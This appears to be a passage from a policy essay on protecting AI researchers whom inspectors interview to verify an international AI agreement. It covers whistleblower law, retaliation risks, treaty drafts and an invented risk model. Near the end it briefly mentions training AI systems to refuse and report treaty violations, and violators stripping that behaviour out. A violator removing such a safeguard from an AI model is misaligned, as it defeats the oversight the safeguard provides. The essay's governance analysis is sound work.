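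The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people other than employees, including contractors and shareholders, and it generally makes the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. But it does not override rules on classified information, and a researcher dismissed in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce in a European court.

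The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still in committee at the start of 2026. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or failures to respond to substantial dangers from AI. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which is already in force, gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but only if they disclose it to particular recipients.

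| Rule | Protected recipients | Does it cover an international inspector? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | No |
| EU directive | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies, and the public in some cases | Only if the inspector works for an EU body or a designated authority |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | No |
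| Defend Trade Secrets Act | US federal, state and local officials, and lawyers | No |

METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not among the recipients SB 53 covers either. The OpenAI researchers might still have a claim if they had raised a covered danger with the right people inside the company, but the public accounts do not show whether they did.

Adding inspectors to these lists would leave another gap. Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but inspectors also need ordinary facts, such as who ran an experiment and how many chips it used. A researcher who truthfully says that the lab complied with the treaty has reported no violation, but the employer might still dismiss them for revealing how the lab trains its models.

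### Foreign states and violent groups

No state is known to have killed someone for their AI research. The AI specialist who died in Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 may have been killed only because they lived near another target. The United States and China also have strong reasons not to kill each other's researchers. Either could retaliate, and a large field that publishes much of its work can replace most individuals more easily than a small secret weapons programme can. The danger could grow if a government believed that a few people in a rival state were about to build something catastrophic.

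Researchers who travel abroad for interviews could be detained there. The Next Web reported that Chinese officials feared the United States might hold AI executives as diplomatic leverage. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and China detained two Canadians days later. All three went home in September 2021. A government could cite such cases to refuse interviews abroad, even if it did not fear for its researchers.

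Private individuals may also threaten AI staff. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a reported threat from someone once associated with an anti-AI group. Criminals might also threaten a researcher to get access to a model, though this is speculation. Publishing interviewees' names would increase both dangers for those not already well known.

### Two researchers and the decision rule

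The rule from the first section, that a scientist speaks if B is greater than p × H + C, can show how these dangers combine. Suppose a Chinese citizen who works at a lab in Hangzhou knows that the lab has hidden a banned training run. Another Chinese citizen, who works at a lab in San Francisco on an H-1B visa, knows the same about that lab. The numbers in this example are invented. Each scientist values speaking at 10, so B is 10 for both.

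Suppose a researcher in Hangzhou is one of five people who know about a training run. If inspectors reveal it and the government punishes one of the five at random, the researcher has a 0.2 chance of being punished. The state could then do 90 units of harm through prison, exit bans and pressure on relatives, and the employer could do 10. Damage to the lab would do the researcher another 4 units of harm whether or not anyone was caught. The expected harm from talking is 0.2 × (90 + 10) + 4 = 24, so the researcher stays silent.

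In San Francisco, the employer, the US government and the Chinese government might each find out and react separately:

- The employer has a 30% chance of tracing the disclosure. Dismissal would cost 25 in pay and shares, and 15 more because the researcher would have to leave the country. This adds 0.3 × 40 = 12.
- The US government has a 5% chance of prosecuting, with a harm of 60, which adds 3.
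- The Chinese government has a 5% chance of punishing the researcher or relatives, also with a harm of 60, which adds 3. The chance is low because the secret belongs to an American company.
- The researcher's own shares would lose value after the disclosure, which adds 6.

The total is again 24, but the two researchers need different kinds of help.

| What changes (all numbers invented) | Researcher in Hangzhou | Researcher in San Francisco |
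|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24, silent | 24, silent |
| A fund replaces all lost pay and shares | 18, silent | 10.5, silent |
| The United States grants permanent residence | 24, silent | 19.5, silent |
| Both of these | 18, silent | 6, speaks |
| China promises not to punish, and the researcher is 90% sure it will keep its word | 7.8, speaks | 21.3, silent |

Money and residence are enough for the researcher in San Francisco, because the risk of losing the job and the fall in share value account for 18 of the 24. They do little for the researcher in Hangzhou, who mainly fears the state and may not be able to leave. A Chinese promise helps that researcher, but only if the researcher trusts it and the interview stays private. If a Chinese official sits in, as Scher's proposal would allow, the chance of discovery rises to 1. Even with the promise, the total is then 19 + 4 = 23, and the researcher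 stays silent.

A US citizen in the same San Francisco job, with no visa to lose and no relatives in China, would still face a total of 7.5 + 3 + 6 = 16.5 and stay silent. Foreign researchers are more vulnerable, but US citizenship alone does not make it safe to speak.

Whether the researcher in San Francisco would talk also depends on what the inspectors ask. If they ask about the researcher's previous job at a Chinese lab, the chance of Chinese punishment might rise from 5% to 30%, and the expected harm from that punishment would rise from 3 to 18. Even with permanent residence and full compensation, the total expected harm would then be 21, and the researcher would talk about the American lab but not the Chinese one.

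## Which protections AI researchers would need

In the invented example, the researcher in Hangzhou mainly needed protection from the government, while the one in San Francisco needed money and permanent residence. Since 2024, specialists in AI governance have published several plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement partly by talking to staff. These plans include many useful protections, but their gaps would matter to both researchers.

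### What the proposals offer

A government could start by interviewing staff at labs in its own country. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggests that an agency could regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues propose that international inspectors interview key staff when they visit AI developers. For whistleblowers, they recommend legal support, job protection and cooperation between states so that protection works across borders. They also warn that a determined state might physically or digitally block employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person meetings as a remedy.

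Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want interviews held in neutral locations with guaranteed privacy and safety. They also want whistleblowers to have asylum and reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. They estimate that interviews and whistleblower programmes could be ready in less than a year, while most technical checks need years of development. If governments made an agreement soon, inspectors would therefore depend heavily on what people told them.

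*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for the meetings themselves. The inspected side would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. All visits would be the same length, so that a longer one would not reveal a whistleblower. The two sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask, and employees could report inspectors who pressed them for other secrets.

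Scher and colleagues have written a full draft agreement. Article IX provides for interviews with people who used to do restricted AI research or who work in neighbouring fields. Article X protects whistleblowers and "Associated Persons", meaning relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of them. It bans retaliation by dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, visa cancellation or restrictions on movement, and voids confidentiality agreements that would limit a protected disclosure. Member states must also protect whistleblowers' identities and offer them and their families asylum and travel documents for safe passage.

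Scher would add financial rewards, modelled on a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

There is a little evidence that AI researchers will talk to outsiders who promise anonymity. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) drew on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with at least seven current and four former research scientists from frontier AI companies. Before asking anything, the interviewers explained how they would protect anonymity. But they wanted opinions and forecasts, and sharing those is much less risky for a researcher than revealing that an employer has broken a treaty.

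### Home-state oversight of interviews

Under Article IX of the draft agreement, the United States and China conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state may oversee the interviews "to ensure no misconduct". This could allow government minders to sit in, as they did in Iraq. The draft also leaves open whether American and Chinese interviewers would work together. If they did, a Chinese researcher would have to answer questions from both governments.

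The home state has a legitimate reason to monitor interviews, because a foreign interviewer might demand trade secrets or threaten the researcher. A government with no way to detect this would probably refuse interviews altogether. But it can guard against misconduct without hearing the researcher's answers. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for checking what a lab has declared to inspectors. The lab loads its declarations onto a computer, and an employee reads the ones about their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen. Both sides can then confirm that the employee has read the declarations and that the inspectors have not.

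During an interview, the home state's official could wait outside while a neutral observer approved by both states sat in the room and could stop the questioning. Employees should take complaints about inspectors to this observer. If they had to take them to their own government, the government would have an excuse to question every one of them about what happened in the room.

### Secret names that both governments receive

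Article X allows disclosure of a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. But its fourth paragraph requires the agreement's technical body, which coordinates inspections, to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering or withholding any. Read literally, this means that if a Chinese researcher reported a hidden data centre under their own name, the body would have to give that name to Beijing. The draft penalises unauthorised disclosure of identities, but a disclosure the agreement requires would almost certainly count as authorised.

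A lawyer could argue that the specific rule on identities overrides the general rule on information. The draft also allows anonymous reports, which leave the technical body with no name to pass on. That helps whistleblowers but not interviewees, whose names the inspectors know. A whistleblower may also go straight to a member state, and the paragraph would not require the United States to tell China who had contacted it. But a researcher who secretly contacts a rival government looks much more like a spy than one who answers an international inspector's questions.

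The paragraph is there because neither government would trust the technical body to decide what that government may know. It could be amended to keep full access to the evidence but exempt witnesses' identities. The body would withhold a witness's name, and any details that reveal it, from every state with power over that person through citizenship, work, residence or relatives. The US government could then learn who had talked in Hangzhou, while the Chinese government would receive the substance of what the witness said in a form that hid the source. For the Chinese citizen in San Francisco, the body would have to keep the name from both governments. Each government could appoint a judge from a third country to confirm that the witness existed and was in a position to know.

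Even this repair fails when so few people knew the information that it points to its source.

### Interviewees who report no violation

The draft protects people who, in good faith, provide credible information about violations or other activities that seriously risk human extinction. They don't have to volunteer the information, so an interviewee who reveals a banned training run in answer to a question should qualify. An interviewee who describes a lawful project may have no protection, as under existing whistleblower laws. The clause on confidentiality agreements covers only protected disclosures, so it has the same gap.

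The best defence of the text is that it also protects researchers who give evidence that no violation occurred, because such evidence is still information about a suspected violation. A court might accept this argument, but researchers should not have to rely on that when deciding whether to talk. Limiting protection to people who report violations also exposes them, because claiming protection reveals what they told the inspectors.

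The agreement could instead protect everyone inspectors invite to an interview, from the moment they are invited, whatever they say and even if they decline. It could exclude deliberate lies from protection, provided that a neutral panel decides what counts as one, because otherwise a government could prosecute any unwelcome answer as a lie.

Researchers who took part in banned work are harder to protect. Article IX requires states to punish such work, and a note in the draft suggests that governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Article X counts criminal action against a whistleblower as retaliation, but it leaves unclear whether a state could still prosecute that person for the banned research. A workable compromise would bar courts from using a witness's answers, or evidence found through them, against that witness.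 Prosecutors could still bring a case based on independent evidence.

Another of Scher's proposals makes such a rule more important. At least five employees from different parts of a lab would regularly sign a statement that no banned research was going on. Someone who had signed a false statement under pressure would also have to admit to signing it if they later told inspectors the truth. The agreement should let people correct a false statement without punishment.

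### Force against data centres

Article XII lets member states use force as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence. Its examples include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military action against AI hardware and the facilities that enable AI development. The examples do not include attacks on people, but the list is not exhaustive and the article does not forbid such attacks. The attackers' duty to limit harm to civilians applies only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a weak assurance for technicians working at a targeted facility.

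The draft requires an attacker to publicly identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and its defenders can point out that killing a programmer would be very difficult to justify in such a statement. The agreement's Executive Council would also review each attack, but it acts by consensus and at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could block a ruling against itself. The draft also cites Israel's air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, and Israel deliberately killed nuclear scientists in the same war.

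An added clause could forbid member states from killing, abducting or detaining people for their knowledge of AI, and from using interview records to choose targets. It could also require a warning before a strike on a data centre. An hour's notice would give staff time to leave but not to remove thousands of chips, though the lab might be able to copy a model elsewhere. The clause would not bind states outside the agreement, and a member might break it if it believed a few people were about to cause a catastrophe. It could still discourage attacks in less extreme circumstances, and governments would find it harder to refuse interviews by citing the danger of assassination.

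### Before the interview

A workable protocol can take its basic routine from these proposals, but it also needs safeguards inferred from what happened in Iraq and Iran. Nobody has tested this combination with AI researchers.

If many employees visited inspectors regularly, as Baker and colleagues propose, an invitation would be unremarkable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If each met a pair of inspectors for half an hour twice a year, the interviews would take 10,000 inspector-hours. An inspector doing four hours of interviews a day, 220 days a year, would manage 880 hours, so about a dozen inspectors could do the work with help from interpreters and analysts. Including every supplier would be much harder, because the chip manufacturer TSMC alone has around 100,000 employees.

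A lab could leave the people who know most off the list, or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the list with publications and social media, and check that visitors have the knowledge their jobs require. An impostor could also expose the deception during the visit.

Researchers would need a secrecy waiver before they spoke to inspectors. This is an inference from the Chinese and American laws that could send them to prison for talking. The draft agreement bans prosecution of whistleblowers, but a researcher would be safer if national law explicitly made it legal, in advance, to answer an agreed list of questions. The waiver should cover state secrets, trade secrets and export controls, and apply to all staff.

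The proposal for advance visas is also an inference. Host countries could issue them to all 5,000 people and their immediate families before the first interview, so that holding one would not single anyone out. If each person had a spouse and two children, that would be 20,000 visas, though most people would probably never use them. Governments that fear losing their experts would object, so a visa could become valid only when a neutral office found that its holder was in danger or the home state announced that it was leaving the agreement.

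A visa helps researchers only if their government lets them leave. The draft bans restrictions on movement as retaliation, but that would not cover China's reported travel approvals for AI researchers, which apply even to those who have told inspectors nothing. The agreement would therefore need to separately require governments to let interviewees and their families leave the country.

### During the interview

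Baker and colleagues favour a building near the lab, while Scher and Thiergart want a neutral location. Staff could visit a nearby building without needing permission to travel abroad, but the home state could more easily watch it or plant microphones there. A sensible compromise would be a building in the same city as the lab, with the legal immunity of an embassy. Inspectors should control its construction and search it regularly, since legal immunity does not stop eavesdropping.

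The agreed questions could cover the size and purpose of training runs, who worked on them, which chips they used, and whether the lab's declarations were accurate. Baker and colleagues would let employees describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but hand over models, data or code only through technology that keeps them confidential. These limits would reduce what inspectors learn, but they would also give the home state less reason to treat every interview as espionage.

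Wasil and colleagues recommend legal support for whistleblowers, but it would be useful to every interviewee. A treaty fund, rather than the employer, should pay the lawyer. Interviewees should be able to choose a lawyer from another country, because one whose licence depends on the home state might face the same threats as the client.

Interviews should leave no recording that the home state can obtain. The academic interviewers recorded their conversations on Google Meet, which would be unsuitable here because a company in one of the two rival states would handle the file. Inspectors could take notes under a code number instead. Every interviewee could leave with the same certificate, stating only that they had attended and that the observer had seen no misconduct. The certificate would not prove that an interviewee had kept quiet, but no other interviewee would have such proof either.

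Half an hour may be too short for someone with a complicated story. If ten people have more to tell, inspectors could call back 200 people, those ten and 190 chosen at random. The chance that any given person called back had disclosed something would then be only 5%. The people chosen at random should stay as long as the others.

### After the interview

Article IX allows inspectors to monitor where AI researchers work so that they can find people doing banned research. Records from this monitoring could also reveal reprisals. Suppose a lab has 400 employees and inspectors randomly choose 200 to interview in the first year. If 30 of them lose their jobs that year, compared with 12 of the 200 who were not interviewed, the difference would arise by chance less than one time in 100. Nobody has made such a comparison for the Iraqi scientists. The method works only while some people have not yet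 been interviewed, and it would not detect a government that punished only the two or three people it suspected most. Inspectors would therefore also have to see former interviewees in person for several years and investigate if one failed to appear.

Scher suggests research into lie detection, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie-detection technology, because governments could abuse it. They are right to be cautious, because although a reliable lie detector would help inspectors, the home state could also use it to check whether any returning employee had revealed a secret, and confidentiality would no longer protect them.

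A salary guarantee would cover people who lose their jobs, and it should not depend on what they told inspectors. Asylum under Article X would cover those in greater danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may need to amend or supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention so that reporting AI violations qualifies a person for protection. That change should also cover ordinary interviewees.

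Under the draft, mistreating a whistleblower violates the agreement, with possible penalties that include sanctions and the loss of AI hardware. But the Executive Council can impose these only by consensus, so China or the United States could veto a penalty against itself. An accused state should have no vote, and an independent panel should decide. States could also deposit money in a third country in advance, which the panel would use to compensate victims.

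A faster penalty could use the agreement's control over chips. Article VII already requires a state to switch off AI hardware if inspectors cannot verify how the hardware is being used. The panel could apply the same rule to a lab whose employee disappeared after an interview, until inspectors had seen that the person was safe. The Council's members can veto the technical body's decisions, so this too would require a change to the draft. The panel would also have to watch for reprisals faked by a rival to get a lab shut down.

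The same invented numbers from the Hangzhou example show roughly how credible the home state's promise not to punish the researcher must be. The government can do 90 units of harm and the employer 10. If d is the chance that the government breaks its promise, the researcher speaks when 0.2 × (90 × d + 10) + 4 is less than 10, so d must be below about 22%.

| Conditions (all numbers invented) | Highest chance of a broken promise at which the researcher speaks |
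|---|---|
| Private interview, no compensation | 22% |
| Private interview, a fund replaces all lost pay and shares | 56% |
| An official hears the answers, the same fund | 11% |
| An official hears the answers, no compensation | Silent even if the promise is certain |

Compensation and privacy therefore reduce how much the researcher has to trust the government. If an official is listening and the researcher won't be compensated, even a completely reliable promise from the government is not enough, because retaliation by the employer and damage to the lab would by themselves outweigh the benefit of speaking.

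A state's duties towards witnesses should also continue after it withdraws from the agreement. Article XV lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice and contains no clause on people who have already talked to inspectors. The notice period should give them time to leave the country.

The table lists what each protection can do about the four sources of harm.

| Protection | Origin | Home state | Employer | Foreign states | Violent groups |
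|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular visits of equal length by many staff | Baker and colleagues | Hides who disclosed something | Hides who disclosed something | Hides whom inspectors consider important | Little effect |
| Private room with a neutral observer | Privacy from Scher and Thiergart; observer inferred | Keeps answers secret if the room is secure | Keeps answers secret | Limits pressure from interviewers | None |
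| Identities withheld from states with power over the witness | Inference | Lowers the chance of discovery | Lowers the chance of discovery | Helps if nobody leaks the names | Helps if nobody leaks the names |
| Secrecy waiver and limits on use of testimony | Inference | Removes grounds for prosecution | Prevents lawsuits over secrets | None | None |
| Ban on retaliation with automatic penalties | Ban from Scher and colleagues; automatic penalties inferred | Makes reprisals costly | Allows compensation | None | None |
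| Salary guarantee | Inference | None | Replaces pay, but not a large shareholding | None | None |
| Asylum and advance visas | Asylum from Scher and colleagues; advance visas inferred | Strong if the whole family leaves | Ends dependence on a work visa | Depends on the host | Puts distance between them |
| Ban on attacking researchers | Inference | None | None | Restrains members only | None |

A treaty has the least influence over violent groups, because they have not signed it. Researchers would need ordinary police protection from them, and inspectors could help by never publishing interviewees' names.

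### Would states sign a treaty that rewards defection?

Scher and colleagues concede that payments to whistleblowers may look like paying citizens to betray their country. China already limits its AI experts' travel, and few governments would welcome a treaty that offered their best researchers money and a foreign home. This is a strong objection to large rewards. Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed allegations, which reduces the incentive to invent them but does not make the payments less offensive to the accused state.

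Unlike a salary guarantee, rewards can be large enough to motivate rich AI researchers. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The case ended in a $415 million settlement, and the whistleblowers received $83 million in total. But the US programme funds its awards from penalties, and a treaty violation might not produce a fine. Member states would then have to fund the rewards themselves, and the accused state would be helping to pay its own citizens to report it.

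The objection is much weaker against a secrecy waiver, private interviews and a ban on reprisals. These do not require anyone to leave or change sides, and each government would benefit from them when its inspectors questioned the other's researchers. A government that expected to cheat would still refuse, but an honest one that feared leaks might refuse too, so other states could not treat a refusal as proof of bad intentions. Negotiators could leave out rewards and keep asylum as a last resort for people whose government had broken its promise not to punish them. A state could then avoid losing anyone to asylum by keeping that promise.

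### Could inspectors recruit spies or staff?

Governments have good reason to worry about this under the draft agreement. It lets the United States and China conduct the interviews themselves, and their separate compliance checks would build on their intelligence services. An interviewer could learn which researchers are unhappy, short of money or worried about relatives, and one of the interviewer's colleagues could approach them later. UNSCOM's links with intelligence agencies show that the concern is realistic. Interviewers might also tell an AI company in their own country whom to hire.

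Inspectors from third countries would reduce the risk, though an intelligence service could recruit them too. The agreement could forbid interviewers from discussing jobs, money or visas, and ban them from working for an intelligence service or AI company for several years afterwards. The observer would enforce the limits on discussion during the interview, but nobody could prevent the two from meeting elsewhere later.

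Scher also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for an illegal project to catch those who accept. Such operations might deter secret research, but they should be separate from the interviews. If the same authority ran both, researchers could not tell whether an inspector was offering confidentiality or testing them. A home state could exploit the confusion by sending false inspectors to test its employees' loyalty. Holding interviews only in a known building, with the observer present, would make that much harder.

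An agreement that stopped frontier AI research everywhere would reduce the value of poaching staff, since a new employer could not lawfully use their skills for that work. Those skills would still be valuable if the agreement collapsed. The risk of recruitment is therefore a good reason to restrict who conducts interviews and what interviewers may offer. It is a weaker reason to oppose interviews altogether, because intelligence services can already find AI researchers through their publications.

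### Fewer witnesses as AI does more of the research

Talking to staff works best when many people would have to keep a violation secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those counts leave out Microsoft's staff and many people at suppliers and data centres. But Scher warns that once AI can do the research, a violator may need only computing power.

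Some human witnesses would probably remain, because someone has to decide on the project, buy the chips, build and maintain the data centre, and supervise the systems. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, security guards and finance staff among the people who might notice an undeclared facility. Protections that cover only researchers would leave these workers out. They face less danger from foreign assassins than a leading scientist does, but they usually have less money and fewer chances to work abroad, so a modest salary guarantee could make a bigger difference to them.

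Baker and colleagues also suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could have this behaviour removed, but the people who removed it would become potential witnesses.

Automation also changes which protections work. When only a handful of people know about a training run, confidentiality protects them poorly, and they would have to rely mainly on asylum and on penalties that deter reprisals. Confidentiality will help most while AI research still needs large human teams, which is an argument for setting up the visits early.
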